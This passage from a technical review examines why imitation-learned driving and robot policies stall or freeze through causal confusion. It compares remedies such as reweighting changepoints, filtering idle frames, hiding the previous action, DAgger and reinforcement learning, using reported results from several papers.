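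By the same estimate, about 54 trips in 100 failed without a collision with class weights, and 78 with boosting. Both policies also drove slowly, so these methods may have made inaction worse. Wen and colleagues don't explain this result, but it shows that weighting the wrong frames can do more harm than leaving the data unweighted.

In the paper, the researchers directly observed stalling only in a toy simulation of a straight road with one traffic light. The unweighted history policy sometimes stopped at an apparently random place and did not restart, and changepoint weights removed those failures. But average success rose only from 95.1% to 97.8%, and the researchers don't say how many of the failures were stalls.

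The method also helped on three simulated robots controlled using only camera images. For these tasks, the weight increased smoothly with the prediction error. The average reward rose from 740 to 951 for the one-legged Hopper, from 615 to 819 for the Half-Cheetah and from 614 to 769 for a two-legged walker.

Choosing between the driving policies by held-out error would have meant choosing the one that drove worse. In the version with a speed input, giving changepoints more weight reduced the held-out error on changepoints from 0.048 to 0.037 but raised it on other frames from 0.010 to 0.013. Other frames are far more common, so the overall held-out error rose even though the car drove better. In situations that the policies themselves reached, the weighted policy had an error of 0.07, compared with 0.11 for the unweighted policy.

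Results varied little when the researchers changed the weight from 5 to 4 or 6. Much heavier weights sometimes made the policy fit ordinary frames so poorly that the car couldn't stay in its lane. In the red-light example, a weight of 5 would raise the chance of going on the cue to only 32%, so a car with such an unreliable cue would still be stuck. The method could also make the policy worse if the recordings contain errors, since wrongly recorded actions are hard to predict and would get extra weight.

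### Removing idle frames from game and robot recordings

The clearest measurement of inaction comes from the video game Minecraft. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an OpenAI model trained by behavior cloning on videos of people playing. The null action, meaning no key press or mouse movement, made up 35% of people's actions, but early versions of the model often chose it more than 95% of the time. If the model's stretches of activity were as long as people's, its pauses must have averaged about 35 times as long as theirs.

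The researchers compared four treatments of the data: keeping every null action, removing all of them, removing only runs of 3 or more, and removing only runs of 21 or more. They counted the null actions the model took when it played and measured how often it crafted various items. Filtering generally helped and increased every crafting rate. Removing runs of 3 or more worked slightly better than removing every null action, perhaps because some short pauses are useful, such as waiting for something in the game to finish.

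Removing the null actions didn't always stop the model from choosing them. In an earlier design, the model decided independently whether to press each key. Suppose people either move forward and attack or move left and drop an item, with equal probability. A model that decides on each key separately will press each of the four keys half the time, and will press none of them one time in 16, although no person ever did that. The earlier design chose far more null actions than one that considered the keys jointly, even though its training data contained none. The cause can be how the policy represents its choices, as with the robot arms that stalled after training on data without pauses.

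Robotics researchers have also traced freezing to idle actions in their data. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a vision-language-action model trained partly on BridgeData V2, a large collection in which every demonstration began with an all-zero action. A policy trained on the original recordings often predicted all zeros and froze. Dropping the first step of each demonstration prevented this in most cases.

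The same researchers wanted to compare their model with RT-2-X, an earlier model that was trained without this correction and that they couldn't retrain. Its most likely action was often to do nothing, so they made it take its second most likely action at every step, and it performed much better. This is good evidence that the policy had learned a useful action but ranked it below staying still. Taking the second choice only when the first was all zeros worked less well, perhaps because querying the model again briefly interrupted the robot's movement.

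This kind of filtering is now an ordinary cleaning step. *VLA-OS* (2025) follows OpenVLA in cleaning LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The filter removes an action if the commanded movement and rotation are both near zero and the gripper doesn't change. The last condition matters because an arm has to hold still while it opens or closes its gripper. The researchers also discarded demonstrations that failed when replayed. They didn't test how much the filter reduces freezing.

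In *CogACT2*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) clean a much larger collection, about 9,800 hours of robot demonstrations. They mark frames as static if the robot moves slowly and the images barely change, then remove static intervals except at key events. Their experiments vary the training data, the action format and the underlying language model but not this filter, so its effect is unknown. They describe one robot that emptied a washing machine and then stayed near the opening instead of withdrawing its arm. A pretrained version withdrew properly, but the pretraining also gave it thousands of hours of extra experience.

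Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *FrameSkip*, provide the best controlled test of filtering. Their method scores every frame of a demonstration by

score = 0.6 × change in action + 0.2 × change in image relative to action + 0.2 × closeness to a critical stage.

Each term ranges from 0 to 1 within a demonstration, and the score rises further when the gripper changes state. People labeled the critical stages, such as grasping and release, in 5% of the demonstrations. The main version keeps the top 20% of frames. After a warm-up on all the data, training alternates between five batches of these frames and one batch from the full recordings.

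The method also reweights the frames it keeps, because when the training code requests a deleted frame, the system supplies the next frame it kept. If the filter deleted all the stay frames at the red light and kept the go frame, a request for any of those 200 frames would return the go frame.

The researchers trained the same kind of vision-language-action model on each version of the data and tested each model on three simulated benchmarks. RoboCasa-GR1 uses a two-handed robot, and SimplerEnv uses scenes that weren't in the training data.

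| Training frames | RoboCasa-GR1 | SimplerEnv | LIBERO | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frames | 47.8% | 55.2% | 96.5% | 66.5% |
| Random selection | 47.7% | 56.5% | 96.3% | 66.8% |
| Change in action only | 54.3% | 57.3% | 97.1% | 69.5% |
| Full FrameSkip method | 59.5% | 71.6% | 97.4% | 76.2% |

Selecting frames at random made almost no difference, so the gain comes from which frames remain rather than from having fewer of them. The exact number mattered less; on RoboCasa-GR1, keeping anywhere from 10% to 60% of the frames gave 55% to 60% success, with no clear trend.

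However, Yu and colleagues measured only whether the robot completed its task. Extra training on grasping and release could make a robot more precise without making it less likely to freeze. Chen and colleagues found that removing small movements nearly eliminated idling but often lowered overall success. A test of this remedy for stalling would therefore have to report both task success and idling.

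### When large networks ignore the weights

Weights may also not have a lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had almost disappeared. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%). *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading effect on the same images.

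The reason is that a large network can classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to sacrifice one class for the other. For an example that the network gets right by a margin m, the logarithmic loss is close to e⁻ᵐ. A weight of 199 changes this to

199e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − 5.3).

The weight therefore has the same effect as moving the example 5.3 units closer to the decision boundary. Training keeps enlarging the margins, so this fixed shift matters less and less. Xu and colleagues prove that for linear models, the weights then affect only how quickly training approaches its final boundary. A policy trained on squared or absolute error has a similar problem. If it matches every recorded action exactly, its total error is zero whatever the weights are.

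But if the same input appears with different actions, no network can get every example right, and Xu and colleagues show that the weights then still affect the final result. This applies to the policy that sees only speed, because its 199 stay frames and one go frame look identical. A network with a camera might be able to get every example right by memorizing a detail in the image of each go frame, such as a cloud or a parked car.

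Wang and colleagues later found a way to preserve the effect of the weights. They blame the exponential shape of the loss function and replace it with one that falls more slowly as the margin m grows, for example as 1/m. A weight of 199 then has the same effect as dividing the margin by 199, which matters however large the margin gets. In their image experiments, this improved test accuracy by up to 9% over a weighted logarithmic loss.

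Stopping early also works. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With weights, the network learned to distinguish all four digits by about step 70. Without them, it began to tell the two rare digits apart only around step 183. In a simplified mathematical model, training eventually reached the same solution with or without weights. The best weight may also depend on the number of examples, not just the imbalance. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reports that when researchers retrained only the last layer of an image classifier, the rare class needed a larger weight if they had more examples.

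These experiments trained image and text classifiers, not policies that act, so they show only what could happen to a driving or robot policy. Wen and colleagues' driving networks were far from fitting all their data. Even on the training recordings, their average error at changepoints was 0.057 without weights and 0.045 with them, so it makes sense that the weights still had an effect. Brief training may also preserve the weights' effect. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT with extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas people usually stop after three or four. The risk of weights losing their effect is probably greatest for a large robot policy that trains for a long time on a few dozen demonstrations.

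In such a case, deleting idle frames may work better than giving them less weight. Byrd and Lipton found that removing part of one class changed the network's predictions, and weighting the remaining examples didn't reverse the change. Repeating the go frames is equivalent to weighting them, so it would probably work no better. If a network has already memorized one start at one junction, 199 copies of it add nothing, but recordings of starts at other junctions could still help it recognize the light.

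## Does hiding the misleading input work?

If a car stays stopped because its policy's inputs reveal that it is already stopped, an alternative to reweighting is to hide that information. This has often raised success rates, but only two of the main studies counted stalls. In both, the drop in stalls seems to have come mostly from training the policy to interpret the scene, rather than from hiding the information.

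### What the policy loses

The misleading input is often useful too. Suppose two cars are 20 meters from a stop line, one traveling at 50 km/h and the other at 10 km/h. The first has to brake hard, at about 4.8 meters per second squared, and the second at only about 0.2. A single camera image can look the same from both cars, so a policy that sees nothing else can't tell how hard to brake. A policy without any history also loses track of a cyclist who has just passed behind a parked van.

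*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* measures how much this hurts performance on the NoCrash benchmark. The table gives results per 100 trips in dense traffic, in the town and weather used for training, averaged over three training runs. None of the policies had a speed reading. The last column is the number of timeouts divided by the number of trips without a collision.

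| Policy | Successes | Collisions | Timeouts | Timeouts among trips without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | 13.1 | 76.4 | 11.1 | 47% |
| Seven images | 34.1 | 30.2 | 36.1 | 52% |
| Seven images, history dropout | 35.6 | 45.3 | 20.3 | 37% |
| Seven images, adversarial training | 31.2 | 34.4 | 35.3 | 54% |
| Seven images, residual prediction | 52.0 | 25.0 | 23.3 | 31% |

Hiding the six earlier images cut timeouts by more than two-thirds, but mostly because the cars crashed before time ran out. Among trips without a crash, the share of timeouts hardly changed. This comparison is rough because a timeout can also mean the car drove slowly, and the seven-image policy's timeouts varied widely between training runs. Still, it fits the TransFuser result that a policy can get stuck even when it sees only one moment of input.

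### Hiding the history at random

Dropout hides part of the input at random during training but supplies all of it when the policy drives. Zhou and colleagues describe an early example in ChauffeurNet, a driving planner by Bansal and colleagues. Its training hid the car's past positions on half of the examples, so the network had to learn to use other cues on those.

A weakness of this approach is that a network may be able to tell when the history is missing. It can then learn one rule for examples without a history and keep the copying rule for the rest. The history is always there when the car drives, so the network uses the copying rule.

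In the NoCrash results, history dropout made the policy behave more like the single-image one, with fewer timeouts and more collisions. Wen and colleagues tested dropout on six simulated bodies in their 2020 experiments, and it scored lower than an ordinary history policy on five. On the Half-Cheetah, dropout lowered the average reward from 820 to 406. They suggest that ChauffeurNet had an easier task because its misleading information was confined to one input, while in their tests it was spread across all past observations.

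Park, Seo and colleagues take a related approach with images in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. They train the policy to attend evenly to the objects in view, so that it depends less on any one of them.

### Training an adversary to find the previous action

Wen and colleagues' own method is more selective. An encoder network turns the recent observations into a list of numbers, e, and a decoder uses e to predict the expert's next action, aₜ. A third network, the adversary, receives e and the true next action, and learns to predict the previous action, aₜ₋₁. The encoder learns to help the decoder while making the adversary fail:

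minimize over encoder and decoder, maximize over adversary: decoder's error on aₜ + λ × (information in e) − α × adversary's error on aₜ₋₁

The constants λ and α weight the last two terms. The middle term, called an information bottleneck, penalizes the encoder for passing on more information than the decoder needs.

The adversary receives the next action because the previous and next actions are usually the same. If the encoder had to remove everything about the previous action, it would also remove most of what the decoder needs. At the red light, an adversary given "go" as the next action must predict whether the car was waiting or already moving. A record of the previous action in e would reveal this, but the color of the light wouldn't, so the encoder can keep the color. The car's speed would also reveal it, so the method puts some pressure on the encoder to discard speed, even though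 it is needed to control a moving car.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on the six bodies, using policies that received the joint positions at two successive moments but no velocities. The table shows average rewards, where higher is better.

| Body | Single observation | History | History with adversary and bottleneck | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
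| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Half-Cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

The method beat both simpler policies on every body, although it still scored far below the expert on the humanoid. Wen and colleagues had seen some ordinary cloned policies never start the Half-Cheetah moving, but they don't report how often this happened with either method. If a Half-Cheetah that never starts scores about zero and no run beats the expert's average, the rewards imply that at most about 6% of runs with the new method failed this way, compared with 39% for the ordinary history policy.

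However, the bottleneck without the adversary scored 1,260 on the Half-Cheetah, so the gain there may not have come specifically from removing the previous action. On the Hopper, both parts mattered. The reward was 473 with only the bottleneck, 683 with only the adversary and 1,086 with both.

On the Hopper, higher held-out error again accompanied higher reward. The policy trained with only the adversary had more than ten times the ordinary history policy's error in predicting the expert's next action, but it earned over twice the reward.

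Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method did not significantly improve performance on image-based tasks. In the NoCrash results above, adversarial training did no better than an ordinary history. On a Half-Cheetah controlled from images, it reduced the average reward from 615 to 270.

### Predicting the change in action

Residual action prediction avoids the adversary by splitting the policy into two streams. A memory stream receives all seven images and learns to predict the change in the expert's action, r = aₜ − aₜ₋₁. A policy stream receives the current image and the memory stream's internal features, m, and predicts the action itself. The policy stream's errors don't alter the memory stream, so they can't train it to supply the previous action.

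The aim is for m to carry information about the next action beyond what the previous one already reveals. In the notation of information theory, this quantity is I(m; aₜ | aₜ₋₁). Once the previous action is known, learning the next action is the same as learning the change, so

I(m; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) = H(r | aₜ₋₁) − H(r | m, aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(r | aₜ₋₁) − H(r | m),

where H measures the uncertainty that remains. The inequality holds because knowing more can't increase uncertainty on average. The recordings fix the first term on the right, so training only has to reduce the second, which means predicting the change well from m.

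This doesn't remove the imbalance at the red light, because a memory stream that always predicts "no change" is wrong on only one of the 200 frames.

Even so, the method did best in the NoCrash comparison. In the test that replaces the earlier images with copies of the current one, it wrongly switched to stopping in 16.2% of cases, compared with 40.9% for the ordinary history policy. In one recorded example, the ordinary policy stops for a pedestrian and never restarts, while the new policy drives on. The researchers say that many of the ordinary policy's failures looked like this, but they counted timeouts rather than stalls.

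In a new town with dense traffic, timeouts fell from 52.0 to 30.7 per 100 trips. Collisions rose from 43.3 to 50.3, perhaps partly because cars that keep moving have more chances to crash.

It is less clear that the method works by hiding the previous action. When the researchers trained the memory stream to predict that action instead of the change, the policy still succeeded on 47.0% of trips, compared with 52.0% for the full method. The gap is about as large as the variation between training runs. But when they gave the seven images to both streams and trained the policy in the ordinary way, success fell to 23.7%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the earlier images out of the stream that chooses the action.

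### Penalizing leaked actions

In *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, Seo, Hwang and colleagues define the harmful leakage that these methods should remove. A policy has none if its action is independent of the expert's previous action once the expert's current action is known. The previous action may influence the policy only through what it has in common with the current one.

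They add a penalty for leakage to the usual training error. Writing φ for the policy's internal summary of its history, they measure the leakage by

I(aₜ₋₁; φ | aₜ) = H(aₜ₋₁ | aₜ) − H(aₜ₋₁ | φ, aₜ).

The first term depends only on the recordings, so reducing leakage means increasing the second. Wen and colleagues' adversary does this, but it requires an extra network and two competing rounds of optimization, which can be unstable. Seo and colleagues replace the adversary with a statistic called HSCIC, which they calculate directly from batches of examples. It is zero on average only when the leakage is zero. They report significantly better results than earlier methods on standard control tasks.

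A policy with no leakage can still be completely inactive. A car that always stays stopped meets the definition, because its action doesn't depend on anything, including the expert's previous action. Only the ordinary training error can teach the policy to go, and at the red light that error is still lower for staying stopped. The penalty can discourage copying without making a weak or rare cue strong enough to act on.

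### Choosing the causes of speed

The methods so far remove a known nuisance variable. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* describes a system that instead tries to find the causes of the expert's speed and ignores everything else. It compresses a bird's-eye view of the surrounding vehicles into 128 variables, then applies a Granger causality test to them. A variable passes if adding its past values to the other available information improves the prediction of the car's speed.

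Only two variables passed. One mostly reflected the positions of the cars ahead and behind, and the other mostly reflected the number of cars ahead. A small network predicts a target speed from the last three values of each variable, while an existing imitation planner supplies the path. A controller then compares the target with the car's actual speed and applies the throttle or brake.

The researchers counted inertia and collisions separately on 100 tasks in each town.

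| Policy | Inertia, training town | Collisions, training town | Inertia, new town | Collisions, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing planner alone | 40% | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| Two selected variables | 6% | 14% | 7% | 31% |
| All 128 variables | 4% | 18% | 4% | 38% |
| Selection after a cruder compression | 77% | 4% | 68% | 12% |
| Constant speed | 0% | 71% | 0% | 71% |

The new system stalled far less than the existing planner, but the causal selection doesn't explain why, since the version with all 128 variables had slightly less inertia than the version with selection. Selection seems to have reduced collisions instead, by four percentage points in the training town and seven in the new one. Inertia more likely fell because both versions predict the target speed from the surrounding traffic, and only the controller uses the car's current speed. The target can therefore rise when the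 road clears, even though the car is stopped.

The fourth row shows the risk of hiding too much. With a compression method that mixed different features of the scene, the selection step left the car stuck most of the time.

Granger causality is also a test of prediction, so it identifies causes only if the data include everything that affects the expert's speed. The researchers left traffic lights out of the data, arguing that in busy towns there was usually another car in front near a light. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a car alone at a light that has just turned green.

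### Does a "causal intervention" change anything in the world?

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, use stronger causal language. They worry, for example, that if other cars in the recordings brake mostly at intersections, a planner may learn to slow down at every intersection, even an empty one. They start from a standard formula for the effect of setting a variable S to the value s:

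P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(Y | S = s, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Here Y is the planner's output and Z is the context that misleads it. The formula weights each context by how common it is overall, instead of how common it is when S = s. It gives the right answer only if Z includes every context that confounds the relationship between S and Y.

The recordings do not include Z, so Tang and colleagues built a substitute. They ran an existing planner over the training data and grouped its internal features into 19 typical patterns for objects, road layouts and the movements of other vehicles. The new planner estimates how much of each feature these patterns account for and subtracts part of that amount.

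The intervention is therefore an adjustment to the network's features. A real intervention on speed would stop the expert's car at random moments and record what the expert did next, which would provide new evidence about what causes the expert's actions. Subtracting features can't provide that evidence, because the patterns come from the same kind of recordings that contain the misleading correlations. A typical pattern may also be a good reason to slow down. In the supplement, Tang and colleagues call their method an approximation and say it doesn't prove they have identified the causal effect.

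The new planner also trains on the same total error as the original, so training still rewards it for relying on the car's own motion if doing so helps it match the recordings.

The claim that the planner has learned true causes therefore depends on the tests, and their results are mixed. Tang and colleagues gave the planner false speeds on recorded drives. When they set the speed to zero, the average error in its planned path rose from 0.54 to 4.80 meters, and the original planner's rose from 0.74 to 6.94. The new planner was more accurate, but both errors grew about ninefold. With a false speed of 100 meters per second, the new planner's error grew elevenfold and the original's 25-fold. Sensitivity to false speeds isn't necessarily a fault, because a planner should use speed to predict where the car will be in three seconds.

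In closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 19.4%. Tang and colleagues don't report whether fewer cars got stuck.

### Keeping the speed and learning when to stop

*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* takes nearly the opposite approach, giving its policy the car's speed and the previous steering, throttle and brake commands. The policy's first stage learns from simulator labels to predict whether the car should stop for a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle, and passes its prediction to a second stage that chooses the controls. Training also adds random noise to the speed and previous commands, which partly obscures the misleading information.

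The researchers compared this with a single-stage policy that had the same inputs but no training on when to stop. They ran the tests in the training town and weather, and recorded inertia if the car stood still for 8 seconds before the timeout.

| Traffic | Inertia, single stage | Inertia, two stages | Success, two stages | Success, two stages without speed or past commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
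| Empty | 17% | 1% | 98% | 82% |
| Regular | 9% | 1% | 90% | 50% |
| Dense | 16% | 6% | 50% | 20% |

For the last column, the researchers replaced the speed and previous commands with random numbers. Success dropped sharply, which shows how useful these inputs were. On empty roads, the full policy also crossed 14% of lights on red, compared with 38% for the single-stage policy. Changing the weights at the red light only trades missed starts for false ones, but this policy reduced both stalls and red-light violations, as we would expect if it had learned to read the scene better.

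The single-stage policy was a weak baseline, though. Codevilla and colleagues' older policy, with its speed input and speed-prediction branch, timed out on only 1%, 0% and 3% of the same three sets of trips, compared with 1%, 1% and 6% for the two-stage policy. The two-stage policy succeeded more often than the older one, but these figures don't suggest that it stalled less. The paper's inertia rates for new weather are also unreliable, because it reports that the single-stage policy failed through inertia on 40% of empty-road trips and succeeded on 72%, which total more than 100%.

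Some of the remaining stalls look like errors of perception. The policy confused some green lights with red ones, and another 18% of the stalls at green lights involved features that most resembled a pedestrian crossing. Hiding the car's speed wouldn't correct these errors.

### A related shortcut in robot corrections

In November 2026, Guo and colleagues reported a case where leaving out one input made a large difference, although it involved a related shortcut rather than inaction. Their small correction network can cancel the fixed robot policy's action because its training target is h − b, where b is the action the policy proposes and h is the action the human operator chooses.

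Suppose the network receives b along with the other inputs, x, and outputs the correction Δ(b, x). Its error is

Δ(b, x) − (h − b) = [b + Δ(b, x)] − h.

The expression in square brackets is the robot's final action, so reducing the error is the same task as predicting the operator's whole action from b and x. The network does not need to build on what the fixed policy already does well.

Guo and colleagues removed b from the correction network's inputs and kept only the size of the movement it proposed. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the fixed policy alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a correction network that received b lowered this to 40.0%, while adding one without b raised it to 95.0%. In many of the failures with b, the gripper hovered over the target, still making small adjustments, until time ran out. A success score would not distinguish this from an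 arm that had stopped moving.

Hiding b probably works only if the correction network is small. The fixed policy computes b from camera images and the robot's joint positions, which the correction network also receives. A large enough correction network could compute b from these inputs and cancel it again, much as a driving policy can infer a hidden speed from successive images.

### How the methods compare

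| Method | What it hides | Useful information at risk | Did the tests measure inaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | All earlier images | Speed and objects now out of view | Timeouts only |
| History dropout | Past inputs, at random during training | Some information about motion | Timeouts only |
| Adversarial training | What the previous action doesn't share with the next | Speed | Timeouts only, in the driving test |
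| Residual action prediction | The previous action, in the memory features | Scene details missing from the current image | Timeouts only |
| Leakage penalty | What the previous action doesn't share with the next | Speed | The penalty measures dependence on past actions, not stalls |
| *Causal Imitative Model* | 126 of 128 variables describing nearby vehicles | Any real cause that fails the test | Yes, at least 15 seconds at almost zero speed |
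| *CausalVAD* | Features that match common patterns | Context that is a good reason to act | No |
| Training on when to stop | Nothing, but it adds noise to speed and past commands | Some precision | Yes, at least 8 seconds at rest |
| Guo and colleagues' correction network | The fixed policy's action, except its size | The direction of the proposed movement | No, it addresses a different shortcut |

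## Do interventions and practice in the environment work?

Hiding a misleading input requires knowing which input misleads, and reweighting can only reuse what the expert did. Neither method adds examples of a car standing at a green light with a clear road. The recordings lack these examples because the expert drives away within a second or so. A policy that drives for itself gets into that situation and stays there, and it can learn that staying is wrong if something supplies the right answer.

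Expert feedback and rewards have both repaired policies that relied on a misleading input, although few of the experiments counted stalls. But a badly designed reward has also taught a car to wait at green lights.

### Asking the expert about the policy's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in 2011. It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. The policy then drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger retrains the policy on the old and new examples together and repeats the cycle.

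Suppose the cloned car from the red-light example waits through 199 red frames and then sits through a minute of green. The expert labels the red frames "stay" and the 600 green ones "go". Together with the original recording, the data now contain 398 stay frames and 601 go frames. When the visual cue for green fires, the chance of a go is

(601 × 0.95) / (601 × 0.95 + 398 × 0.05) ≈ 97%,

up from 9%. Nobody had to choose a weight, because a longer stall automatically produces more go labels. But as with class weights, the car would still run red lights unless the new images also taught the network to recognize them better.

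DAgger needs an expert who can supply actions throughout training. Spencer and colleagues consider this impractical in many cases, because a person has to choose controls quickly for a car that doesn't respond to their input. DAgger's guarantee that errors grow only in proportion to the length of the drive also assumes the policy can learn to match the expert in the situations it reaches.

In the one driving test described so far, Wen and colleagues' extra expert labels raised success by only about two percentage points, compared with ten for changepoint weights.

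### Replacing the expert with a simulator

Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) for cases where the expert is no longer available. It needs a simulator and the stored demonstrations. The simplest version runs the policy in the simulator, estimates how often it visits each situation s, and retrains it on the demonstrations with new weights:

minimize over θ: Σᵢ r(sᵢ) ℓ(π(sᵢ; θ), aᵢ), where r(s) = how often the policy visits s / how often the expert does

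The retrained policy visits different situations, so the process has to repeat.

If the expert spends one frame of a drive stopped at a green light and the stalled policy spends 300, the expert's "go" frame gets a weight of 300. Frames at the red light keep a weight of about 1 because both drivers wait there equally long. The larger weight is enough to make the car go when the light turns green.

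This works only if the ratio uses the true color of the light, which the simulator knows. If the ratio uses only the policy's inputs, a red frame where the cue fires by mistake looks the same as a green one, so both get the same weight and the chance of a go stays at 9%. DAgger avoids this because the expert sees the light's true color when answering.

ALICE also requires the expert to have visited every situation the policy gets into, at least occasionally. If the recordings contain no starts from a standstill, ALICE has none to give extra weight to. A second version, which trains the policy to reach the same next situations as the expert, drops this requirement. But it assumes that the policy can get back to the expert's usual situations in a single step, whatever has happened before, which a car that has fallen 30 seconds behind probably can't do.

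The evidence for ALICE is theoretical. Spencer and colleagues couldn't show an improvement on the standard benchmarks because plain cloning, which is where ALICE starts, did about as well as the expert on most of them. On CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, cloning and the expert both got the maximum score of 500.

### Searching for the inputs to trust

De Haan and colleagues use trials in the environment to find out which inputs the policy should ignore. Their method assumes that the observation consists of n separate factors, each of which either influences the expert or doesn't. A mask specifies which factors the policy may use, so there are 2ⁿ possible masks.

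Training a separate policy for each mask would take too long, so the researchers train one network for all of them. For each training example, they draw a random mask, set the hidden factors to zero, and give the network the remaining factors and the mask. The network can therefore learn a different rule for each mask. This ability was a weakness in history dropout, but it is useful here because the researchers can choose the mask after training.

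They have two ways to choose it. The first uses rewards:

1. Pick a mask at random, favoring factors that have gone with high rewards so far.
2. Let the network act for a whole episode with that mask, and record the total reward.
3. Use linear regression to give each factor a weight, so that the predicted reward for a mask depends on the sum of the weights of the factors it keeps.
4. Repeat, and finally keep the mask with the highest predicted reward.

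With 30 factors there are more than a billion masks, but the regression has to estimate only about 30 weights.

The second way to choose a mask is to ask an expert. The researchers run the network with random masks and find the situations where its action varies most from mask to mask. They ask the expert what to do in only those situations, then choose the mask that best fits the answers. A car stopped at a green light would be one such situation, because the network tends to stay stopped when the mask keeps the speed and to go when the mask hides only the speed.

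De Haan and colleagues tested the search on tasks where they had added the previous action to the inputs. On MountainCar and the one-legged Hopper, the reward search found the correct mask within tens of episodes, and the resulting policy performed nearly as well as one that never received the previous action. GAIL, which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behavior from the expert's, took about 1,500 episodes to do as well on the Hopper. Dropout helped on both tasks, but less than the search did.

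The expert search also found the correct mask on both tasks and scored higher than DAgger with the same small number of expert queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on the Hopper to reach similar rewards. The comparison somewhat favors the search because the inputs did consist of separate factors with one planted nuisance, a structure DAgger doesn't assume.

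The Atari games were harder because their inputs are images. The researchers first trained a network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat. On Pong and UpNDown, the reward search then matched a policy that used the same compression but had no previous action shown on the screen. It also improved the score on Enduro, while dropout helped only on UpNDown. Asking the expert didn't work on these games, possibly because agreement with the expert doesn't reliably predict a high score.

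The method depends on the factors being separate. To test this, de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs with a fixed rotation, so that each resulting number contained some of the previous action. With mixed inputs, the reward after 30 episodes was −145 instead of −137, and the reward with 20 expert answers was −165 instead of −140.

For a stalled car, the bigger limitation may be that the mask stays the same throughout the task. Speed misleads the policy at a green light, but the policy needs it to brake properly. The search also only chooses among policies cloned from the same recordings, so it can't fix the problem if they all stall.

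### Choosing only where the expert starts

A less demanding intervention is to choose the state in which each demonstration begins. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use this to find misleading inputs without using a reward or asking the expert further questions.

Later in a demonstration, nearly all variables correlate because they share a past. The starting state has no past, and drawing it at random removes other common influences on it. The method then keeps an input only if some part of the starting state correlates with both that input and one of the expert's next few actions. Suppose demonstrations start with the car at a random distance from a pedestrian, and chance decides whether the brake light is on. The light then doesn't correlate with anything in the starting state, so the method hides it.

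Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the method almost never hides an input that the expert uses. The proof assumes that the expert's policy doesn't change over time, that the expert responds only to observations that reflect the physical state, within a fixed number of steps, and that a technical condition on the probabilities holds. The method can still fail to hide a misleading input.

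The researchers tested it on CartPole and on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, using images in which a colored square or a dot revealed the expert's previous action. The masked policy did much better than plain cloning on both tasks and came close to a policy trained with the square or dot covered by hand. A gap remained on Reacher, probably because the compressed image didn't separate the dot cleanly from the arm.

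This test wouldn't hide a car's speed, because the starting speed affects how much throttle the expert applies. Choosing the starting states might be more useful than the mask, since each demonstration that begins at rest in front of a green light adds an example of pulling away from a standstill. Pfrommer and colleagues didn't test this on driving.

### Practicing against a recorded driver

Reinforcement learning lets a policy practice without an expert to label its mistakes. In October 2026, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, combined it with imitation by calculating the reward from recordings. Their simulator replays real traffic from the nuPlan driving dataset while the planner controls one car. At each step, the planner receives

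reward = 0.7 × e^(−d/(3k)) + 0.3 × e^(−|v − v*|/4),

where d is the distance between the car and the recorded driver's position, k is how far that driver moved during the step, and v and v* are the two speeds in meters per second. Suppose the recorded driver has left the light and reached 10 meters per second. For a car still standing there, the exponential in the speed term is 0.08 instead of 1, and the position term shrinks as the gap grows. The planner therefore experiences the stall and its cost.

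Canevaro and colleagues trained planners with and without the car's own state (its velocity, acceleration, steering angle and rate of turning). The table shows the planners' overall nuPlan scores out of 100.

| Network | Training | Without own state | With own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Behavior cloning | 61.3 | 54.8 |
| Simple network | Behavior cloning | 54.9 | 53.6 |
| Simple network | Reinforcement learning | 78.8 | 90.4 |

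The extra inputs hurt the cloned transformer but helped the planner that practiced in the environment. However, these two models also had different architectures, and the transformer had about 500,000 parameters compared with the planner's 2.3 million. Comparing the two simple networks is fairer. With the extra inputs, the cloned network lost only 1.3 points, which could be chance, while the one trained with reinforcement learning gained 11.6.

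Even these two planners differed in more than practice. The cloned planner learned from about a million recorded scenes, while the practicing planner learned from 270,000 scenes and 100 million steps of driving. Practice episodes also ended with a penalty if the car hit something or left the road, and the cloned planner had no equivalent. Removing either rule lowered the practicing planner's score by about ten points. The test in the table also replays traffic the same way the training simulator does.

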